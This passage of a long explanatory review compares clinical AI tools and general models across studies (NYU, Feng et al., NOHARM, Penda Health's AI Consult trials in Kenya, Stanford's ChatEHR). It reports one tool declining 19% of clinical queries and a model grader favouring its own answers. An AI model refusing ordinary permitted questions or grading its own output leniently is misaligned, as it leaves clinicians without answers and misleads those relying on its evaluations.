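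UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models declined 1% to 3%. The ranking may depend on how the raters marked refusals. If every refusal got the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give would average about 3.7, roughly the same as Gemini's. Each hospital can decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. A doctor might prefer a refusal to a doubtful answer when a specialist is nearby, but not when working alone on a night shift.

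Raters could leave notes on answers they marked down. The NYU team categorised 101 of these notes and found 153 complaints. Of these, 88 were about missing content, including 33 safety-critical omissions, and only 20 were about factual errors. OpenEvidence received 52 complaints, more than any other system. The counts are only a rough guide because notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards.

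Vishwanath and colleagues could not see how the specialist tools work, so they could only suggest why the tools did worse. They suggest that retrieval may do harm when it brings in the wrong material or when the model combines that material badly with what it learned in training, or that the newest general models are very good at medical questions. The retrieval explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it, and in the journal version the general models could also retrieve documents through web search. The vendors do not disclose which language models their tools run on, so the gap could also come from an old model inside a tool.

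### What the reviewers objected to

The journal's two reviewers had serious doubts about the first version. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models might have learned the answers in training. One reviewer remarked that such tests partly measure how new a model is. OpenAI had built HealthBench and also made both the only grader, GPT-4.1, and the top-scoring model, GPT-5. The researchers had also queried the general models through APIs, which are direct connections for software, but typed every question for the specialist tools into a browser. A browser product may add hidden instructions or cut answers short.

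The NYU team responded mainly with the 100 clinicians' queries. Nobody had published them, so no model could have memorised the answers. The team also replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general models being compared. One reviewer was still unhappy and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The team then declared the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

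Other changes made the claims more modest. The team removed comparisons between the two groups of systems, because two tools and three models were too few to represent their kinds, and limited its conclusion about general ability to "particular tasks". It declined to make the answers equal in length or format, arguing that doctors see the real format and have to work with it. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but the differences in length and format make the study less informative about which system has more medical knowledge.

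The revision introduced another unequal comparison, because the team ran newer general models in February 2026 but used exam and HealthBench answers collected from the specialist tools in September and November 2025. The tools' exam scores are therefore identical in both versions, but their HealthBench scores fell, from 74.3 to 62.6 for OpenEvidence and from 75.2 to 61.3 for UpToDate. The answers were apparently the same, so the change must come from the grading. It is about as large as the gap between OpenEvidence and Claude in the final table. The team tested all the systems at the same date only on the clinicians' queries.

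### The vendors' replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Spichak reports that the company accused the NYU researchers of having an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that they had asked for access to its API to power an in-house medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The preprint did disclose that Oermann consulted for Google, which makes one of the winning models.

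UpToDate criticised the study for its small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce, and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The NYU team had released its marking scheme but only some of the queries. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, also told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that AI models used as graders tend to favour answers that resemble their own.

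OpenEvidence also posted an example of HealthBench cutting its score by 20% for leaving out a particular email header. If the example is typical, a low HealthBench score is weak evidence about medical safety. But Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, notes that the company had advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam a year earlier, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly. The NYU team measured 89.6% on similar questions.

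### A comparison with the opposite result

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with three general models that had web search: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In each comparison, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and judged which was better, and by how much.

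The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

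OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. The researchers were independent of the company and analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. About half the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without one also preferred its answers, by a smaller margin. These checks make simple favouritism an unlikely explanation, but they don't show which answers the other 98.8% of the physicians would have preferred.

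In both studies, the type of system that won was the one the doctors had been using when they asked the questions. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU clinicians tended to send GPT short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. People learn what a tool is good at and adjust their questions to suit it. In terms of the reliability formula, the two studies used different operational profiles, so they could produce different winners even if both measured correctly.

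The mix of questions is only part of the explanation. Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians again rated OpenEvidence most accurate, with its wins exceeding its losses by 14.1 points. The NYU team had placed it fourth of five on HealthBench. The two studies used different samples and versions of the systems, and they also marked answers differently. Feng's physicians chose between two answers, while the NYU team used models to check each answer against a list of criteria.

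Feng and colleagues then had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the models often disagreed with the physicians about the lower rankings, but they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. Model graders can therefore be biased without ranking general models first. The HealthBench criteria may have lowered OpenEvidence's score in the NYU study more than grader bias did.

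### Counting harmful advice

Neither study provides much evidence about rare but dangerous mistakes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure them and greatly expanded the results in July 2026. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies based on the patient's records. Each case also has ten variants, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice.

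In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, proposed giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

To mark such answers, the team first had eight models suggest good and bad actions for each case, then reduced the suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians rated each action, drawn from a panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists. A rating of 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means carrying it out could. Ratings near 5 mean the action is optional or doubtful. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the extreme rating. A model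 then matches each answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Palmer reports that the four specialist tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the 20 general or medically trained models. The specialist tools came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. UpToDate did not take part. An adviser who recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

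More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor will have trouble noticing these, because an answer that leaves out an urgent test can look as good as a complete one. But the figure also reflects strict marking, since the grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages are not rates of injury in actual care.

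When the researchers prompted the systems for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the specialist tools got slightly worse, though the tools stayed ahead as a group. Wu and colleagues think the tools already contain careful instructions of this sort. If so, a hospital could get part of the tools' advantage by writing a better prompt for a general model. All the systems did worse on the variants, but the specialist tools' performance fell less.

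There are two reasons for caution about the tools' lead. First, some vendors gave the researchers API access only after seeing sample cases and the marking scheme. No system did suspiciously well on the published cases compared with the hidden ones, so memorisation is unlikely, but a vendor could still have adjusted its tool to give the kind of answer that scores well. Second, every product tested both ways scored lower when the researchers typed the cases into the browser version, which most doctors use, than when they used the API. The tests took place on different dates, so updates may explain the difference.

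Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still did worse than the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, a problem that a better model would not have solved. Had they adopted everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's contributions. However, the scoring rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may have good reasons to write a shorter plan.

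### General ability against specialisation

Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that scale, general training and reasoning across fields may matter more for medical competence than specialisation. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes earlier evidence for this, in which a general model using a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt matched or beat medically trained models on standard tests. MedGemma's low scores on the NHS records also support this conclusion. Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller bespoke ones once they are large enough.

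This argument is mostly about how to train a model, and a vendor can replace the model inside its tool when a better one appears. The vendor adds a medical library, a search system, instructions and a layout. The NOHARM results and those of Feng and colleagues suggest that these additions can help a good deal, while the NYU results suggest that they can also make the tools worse. None of these studies ran the same model with and without the additions, which would separate the two effects.

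A medical library can also help a tool avoid inventing references, which accuracy scores do not measure. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and found no confirmed fabrications. It did not check whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, so a doctor would still have to read them. Hospitals can also use different systems for different tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and co-wrote the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses but takes difficult cases to a general model.

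### Later models

In November 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer systems in Chinese, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model. Each correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines, but they did much worse when they had to apply the guidelines to patients.

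The researchers used two kinds of patient case. One stated the clinical question and supplied only the facts needed to answer it. The other gave a complete laboratory report, often with irrelevant results, and left the system to work out what was wrong.

| System | Question stated (share of points) | Laboratory report (share of points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8% | 37.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 34.5% |
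| OpenEvidence | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Range for all ten systems | 29.2% to 65.8% | 18.2% to 44.7% |

OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the first kind of case and first on the second, so even one study with one set of graders can produce opposite rankings. On the laboratory reports, the systems earned 77% of the available points on average for spotting the relevant abnormalities, but only 16% for their recommendations.

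Some of the low marks are harsh because the marking scheme gave points for naming the source of a rule, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts did not require this. An answer based on an equivalent international guideline might also have lost points.

None of these comparisons included the strongest general models of late 2026. Those models may well make fewer medical mistakes, but the rankings here have changed with the questions asked and how the answers were marked, as well as with the models.

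### What a hospital can learn from the scores

All these tests use self-contained questions. No system received a particular hospital's drug list, staffing or local procedures, and none could look up a patient's record for facts that the question left out. Wu and colleagues removed much of this context on purpose. In 61% of their cases, specialist reviewers from different institutions added missing details or adjusted the advice, partly so that it would apply beyond one institution. The panel also rated only medical harm to the patient, not costs or effects on the health system.

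That makes sense for a public benchmark, which has to be fair to every system, but it leaves out most context errors. GPT-5.5's answer for the melanoma patient included the caveat that doctors should attempt desensitisation (reintroducing the drug gradually) only where intensive care is available. A doctor in a large teaching hospital could arrange this on site. A doctor in a small hospital might need to transfer her to another city, and a good answer would have to specify where. NOHARM cannot measure whether a system can adapt its answer to the hospital in this way.

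The scores are still useful for ruling systems out. If a system often omits urgent actions when the case is well described, a hospital has little reason to trust it when the description is worse and local rules also apply. But the scores are a poor basis for choosing between the leading systems, because the top-scoring system changed with the source of the questions and the method of marking.

The NYU team's third test comes closest to what a hospital needs, especially NYU Langone, because the queries came from its own clinicians. The six systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content. Other hospitals could copy the method with their own queries, but they would need raters who know the local drug list and referral rules. They would also need many more cases, because a system that gave no harmful answers to 100 representative queries could still give them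 about 3% of the time.

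## A general model as a safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a general-purpose model during ordinary visits since February 2024. The model's answers can therefore affect patients' treatment, unlike those in the tests described so far. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's comments on the clinician's screen. Penda did not train the model on Kenyan data, so any local knowledge the model lacked had to come from the prompt or the notes.

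Most Penda patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers study for three years, work under supervision for another year, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told the American radio network NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

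Penda already had a simpler safety system. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its electronic health record to remind officers what the guidelines required for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also working on quality in other ways. But a decision tree only helps with the conditions it covers, while a general model can comment on any visit.

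### Advice at the press of a button

In the 2024 version of AI Consult, the officer pressed a button during a visit and chose a type of comment, such as a long review of the case or a one-paragraph summary. The prompt described the clinics' setting but contained no Kenyan guidelines, and the tool could not retrieve documents.

Korom and colleagues report that officers used the tool in about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from the system's logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months, so the 60% probably describes a later period. By either figure, officers did not use the tool in a large share of visits. They tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, and some kept it for complicated patients. This is a poor way to catch errors, because an officer who is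 confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to consult it.

The officers mostly trusted the model's advice but complained about its grasp of local practice. It sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya or tests that the clinics rarely did, and its advice on fluids for dehydration could differ from the national protocol. It also mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic, a factual error that a model is more likely to make about a brand with a small market.

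### Two reviews of the advice

In early 2024, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases. It scored each output from 1 to 5, where 1 meant actively harmful, including treatment that was wrong for local conditions. The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one case because the notes lacked detail. It found no unsafe output, which encouraged Penda to develop the tool further, although a sample of 100 can't rule out occasional harmful advice.

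A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. A panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged 99% of the advice consistent with local guidelines but found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would find about eight, and the chance of finding none would be well under one in a thousand, so bad luck can't explain the difference. Penda's staff were assessing their own product and may have been more lenient. The panel may also have been too strict. It rated 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns, but one physician contributed 10 of those, and a later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement.

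Officers also seemed to follow harmful advice more readily than good advice. Their final notes reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) at least in part. The panel found safety concerns in officers' first notes from 547 visits, and the tool's advice led the officer to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Some of this apparent automation bias has a simpler explanation. In most of the major cases, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, so an officer who changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice.

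The panel also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 visits, some of which came from unfamiliarity with local practice. The model read "FGC", the officers' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings are naturally lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The misread abbreviation is obvious to anyone who sees the notes, but a doctor who had only worked at sea level might have agreed with the oxygen warning.

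### Alerts that run in the background

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 kept GPT-4o but dropped the button. Whenever an officer moves on from an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still keep the original decision.

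The prompt now included details about Penda, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of what warranted each alert colour. In one visit, an officer diagnosed a vomiting two-year-old with bacterial tonsillitis and overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. After a red alert about the missed result, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

Penda's main worry was alert fatigue, which sets in when people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. The timing of the checks also mattered. Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after the officer completed each field solved this, but acknowledging a red alert then triggered a new check of whatever the officer was still writing. Officers could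 get stuck in a cycle of pop-ups about unfinished notes until engineers changed the trigger.

Penda also had to decide which problems were serious enough for a red alert. It included missing vital signs, because officers need these readings to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were medically reasonable, but filling all the gaps would have required officers to change drastically how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also adjusted the prompt so that the model would not recommend tests the clinics did not have. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, officers sat waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

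Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, but replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, until they arrived too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

The local material in the prompt did not prevent every context error. Some officers still asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines and for advice that used locally available drugs. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. gpt-oss-120b made the same kind of mistake in the NHS medication reviews, giving warnings that a fact in the record should have ruled out.

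### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half the officers, chosen at random, at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received.

OpenAI paid for this study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who judged the care. Seven of its employees are co-authors. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool. They read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and scored the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

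In the main period, from 1 March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. These are relative reductions. Working back from the study's figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high error rates and an unconventional way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The bar for a treatment error was low, since prescribing an antibiotic with a broader range than necessary could count as one. When two physicians judged the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

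The physicians also saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. An officer who had always listened to patients' chests, but only now began to write it down, would appear to be giving better care. This could explain much of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions, because officers have to record what they prescribe anyway.

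The alert colours corresponded to the physicians' judgements of treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green alert was weak reassurance. For the choice of tests, the colours were almost uninformative, because the error rate was about 30% whichever colour appeared.

However, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which is a large difference in a busy clinic.

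### Before and after the promotion

For the first month, Penda trained officers to use the tool but did not press them to act on its advice. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts than among those who couldn't. Penda checked the alerts, found them generally sound, and began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached officers at each clinic and managers told each officer their own rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate fell from 35–40% to about 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed around 40% among the others.

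The reduction in errors also changed after the first month.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues present the larger effect as evidence for active promotion. Promotion may well have helped, but other things changed at the same time. During the first month, Penda was still adjusting the prompts and thresholds and fixing the slow replies, and at first officers could not reliably see the red alerts. By March the officers had a better tool and a month's practice with it. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, so chance may account for part of the difference. To measure the effect of promotion alone, Penda would have had to finish the tool first and then promote it to only some officers.

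The "left in red" rate is also an imperfect target, because it falls whether an officer clears an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a line to the notes. But for officers with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the problems, or at least the gaps in the notes, that set off the alerts.

Staff filed twelve patient safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool was running silently and produced several red alerts recommending closer examination, but the officer did not have access to it. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but this happened in the early weeks, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts. Penda found no report in which the tool's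 advice had caused harm.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure the effect on patients began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no part in its design, analysis or publication, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. The trial was less independent of Penda, since the paper's authors include Penda staff and two of them hold stock options in the company.

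The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group the officer was in, then reviewed each reported problem and decided whether the treatment had failed. Failures included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

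Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish that the tool helped.

The raw and adjusted figures can differ in direction because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers across the whole network without balancing the numbers within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw total would make the tool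 look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients who had it were at the clinic with more failures. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients at the same clinic. It also stops a few busy officers with unusually high failure rates from dominating the total. In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate was very uncertain.

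The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

### Better notes and half-followed advice

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This result, which came from different judges and without OpenAI's involvement, supports the main finding of the study that OpenAI funded.

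The improvement was harder to see in how officers handled particular conditions. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct treatment, which sometimes meant no antibiotic, when officers had the tool, and 46% did when officers didn't. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison involved only 315 patients. Still, if the tool had greatly improved everyday decisions, some of these figures should have been better with it. Spending on antibiotics was lower with the tool, by about 15 cents per patient after adjustment, and the model cost 4 cents per patient.

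The researchers then had the panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, a combined 91.8%. It considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases. Because the review covered only red alerts, it did not measure how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases and unjustified in the other 716. At least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have come from officers who followed the advice in part, even if the panel objected to all 232 decisions that ignored the advice and all 195 that followed it fully. The panel apparently thought that many officers should have done more of what the model recommended.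 Some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient who refused a test or could not pay for it.

### Why patients did no better

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, called its findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The simplest explanation for the lack of a clear benefit is that the trial was too small to detect one. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, with only 33 during the trial. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

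Expecting the tool to halve treatment failures was optimistic, because officers who had it in the earlier study made only 13% fewer treatment errors. If failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the two studies are compatible.

Most of the errors may also have mattered little to patients in the short run. The physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway. A cold goes away even if a clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic. Other errors do harm too slowly for a two-week trial to detect. The two-year-old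 with untreated anaemia would probably not have counted as a treatment failure. Njeri described a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose fast heart rate set off a yellow alert. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later diagnosed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might not have counted as a treatment failure either.

Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If a trial counts return visits as failures, an officer who correctly refuses an antibiotic could therefore score worse. This probably had little effect here, because prescribing hardly changed.

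Officers fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, which plausibly explains part of the result. The trial tested the tool under ordinary conditions, with no extra incentives to use it, whereas the larger reduction in errors had come during Penda's campaign. But even if officers had followed more of the alerts, the trial might not have found a measurable benefit, because most of the conditions they treated were minor and failures were rare.

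Limits on what the clinics could do are a weaker explanation. A correct diagnosis helps little if the patient cannot get the treatment, and recovery depends heavily on what happens after the visit, but Penda's clinics are better equipped than most in Kenya, with their own laboratories and pharmacies. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that Penda's care was already so good that the tool had little room to improve it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which officers without the tool made treatment errors in more than half of visits, unless many of those errors were trivial.

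The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. About half of Penda's officers had used the new version for eleven weeks, until four days before the trial began. If the trial's random assignment ignored this, about half the comparison group had used it too, and the earlier study suggests that officers learned from the tool. Officers in the comparison group also worked in the same clinics as colleagues who still had it. Both the earlier use and the shared clinics would make the tool's effect look smaller than it would be among officers who had never used it.

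Most likely, AI Consult prevented some errors, few of them would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, and the trial was too small to detect the remaining benefit. A current model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but the panel already considered more than nine in ten red alerts safe or mostly safe, so better advice would not help much unless officers acted on more of it.

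## Hospitals that connect a general model to their own records

AI Consult could use only the notes Penda's officers typed. A hospital patient may have years of notes, scans and test results, which contain much of the context a general model lacks. Several hospitals have therefore connected a general-purpose model to their electronic health records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, the system at Stanford Medicine in California.

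In January 2024, before it introduced ChatEHR, Stanford launched SecureGPT, a private website where staff could use models from several companies with patient data. Unlike ChatEHR, which fetches the record itself, SecureGPT had no link to the records, so doctors had to copy and paste a patient's notes, which was impractical for a long history.

### From a question to an answer

A doctor opens ChatEHR as a tab inside a patient's record, and the record system passes it the doctor's login and the patient's identity. The doctor chooses a time range and the kinds of data to include, such as notes, lab results or documents from other hospitals, and types a question.

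The platform then fetches the data through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health information. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that early versions read from a reporting database that updated only once a night, which was too slow for clinicians making decisions about current patients.

Next, software converts the data into text and measures its length in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A router picks a model that can handle that much text. The longest records run to 20 million tokens. When a record is too long for the model, the platform splits it into pieces, has the model process them in parallel and combines the results.

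The model also has standing instructions to answer only from this patient's notes, not from assumptions or general medical knowledge. If the answer isn't there, it should tell the doctor that the information is missing or may lie outside the chosen time range. To choose the wording, a physician scored three versions of the instructions on five questions about each of ten patients. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, but those from large records can take 50.

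Shah and colleagues describe a case in which this access helped settle a diagnosis. Pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma in records from outside Stanford, and skin pathologists then definitively diagnosed the same cancer. Even a more capable model could not have found the earlier diagnosis without access to those records.

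### Fixed tasks and open chat

Stanford also runs seven automations on the same platform. Each applies a fixed prompt to a fixed selection of data for a group of patients, whereas the chat accepts any question about one patient. One automation looks for inpatients who could move to a less intensive unit, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports that it narrows 150 charts to about 30 likely candidates. Another screens 600 charts for the 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care.

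Each automation uses a fixed question, so experts can supply the right answers for a set of patients. The team tests the model against those answers and repeats the test whenever the underlying model changes. From time to time, the team also fetches some of those patients' records again, which can reveal that a type of document has stopped reaching the model.

Performance varied widely between tasks. In early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for new patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight draft shift summaries for nurses was. In routine use, clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated. That figure covers only patients the automation flagged, so it doesn't measure how many eligible patients the automation missed.

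There is no prepared set of correct answers to check the chat's responses against, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. Stanford sorted the queries into 849 kinds of medical task. Only ten of the twenty most common kinds matched a task in MedHELM, a large medical benchmark that Stanford researchers helped to develop.

Stanford therefore relies partly on its users to catch errors. Before getting access, they watch a video that explains the main features, gives tips on writing prompts and stresses the need to verify answers before using them for decisions. Of 114 people who gave feedback on the video, 99 said it had prepared them, but this doesn't show whether they went on to check the answers. Checking was also laborious, because ChatEHR did not yet link each statement to its place in the record. Shah and colleagues plan to add these links and worry that users will verify less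 as they get used to the tool.

### Errors in the summaries

Summaries were the most common request, so Stanford measured their accuracy before and after the hospital-wide launch in September 2025. Software split each summary into short passages and retrieved the most similar passages from the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then assessed whether the record supported every relevant fact. Shah and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if it had no basis in the record and as an inaccuracy if it contradicted it.

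| | Pilot (July 2025) | After launch (September to December 2025) |
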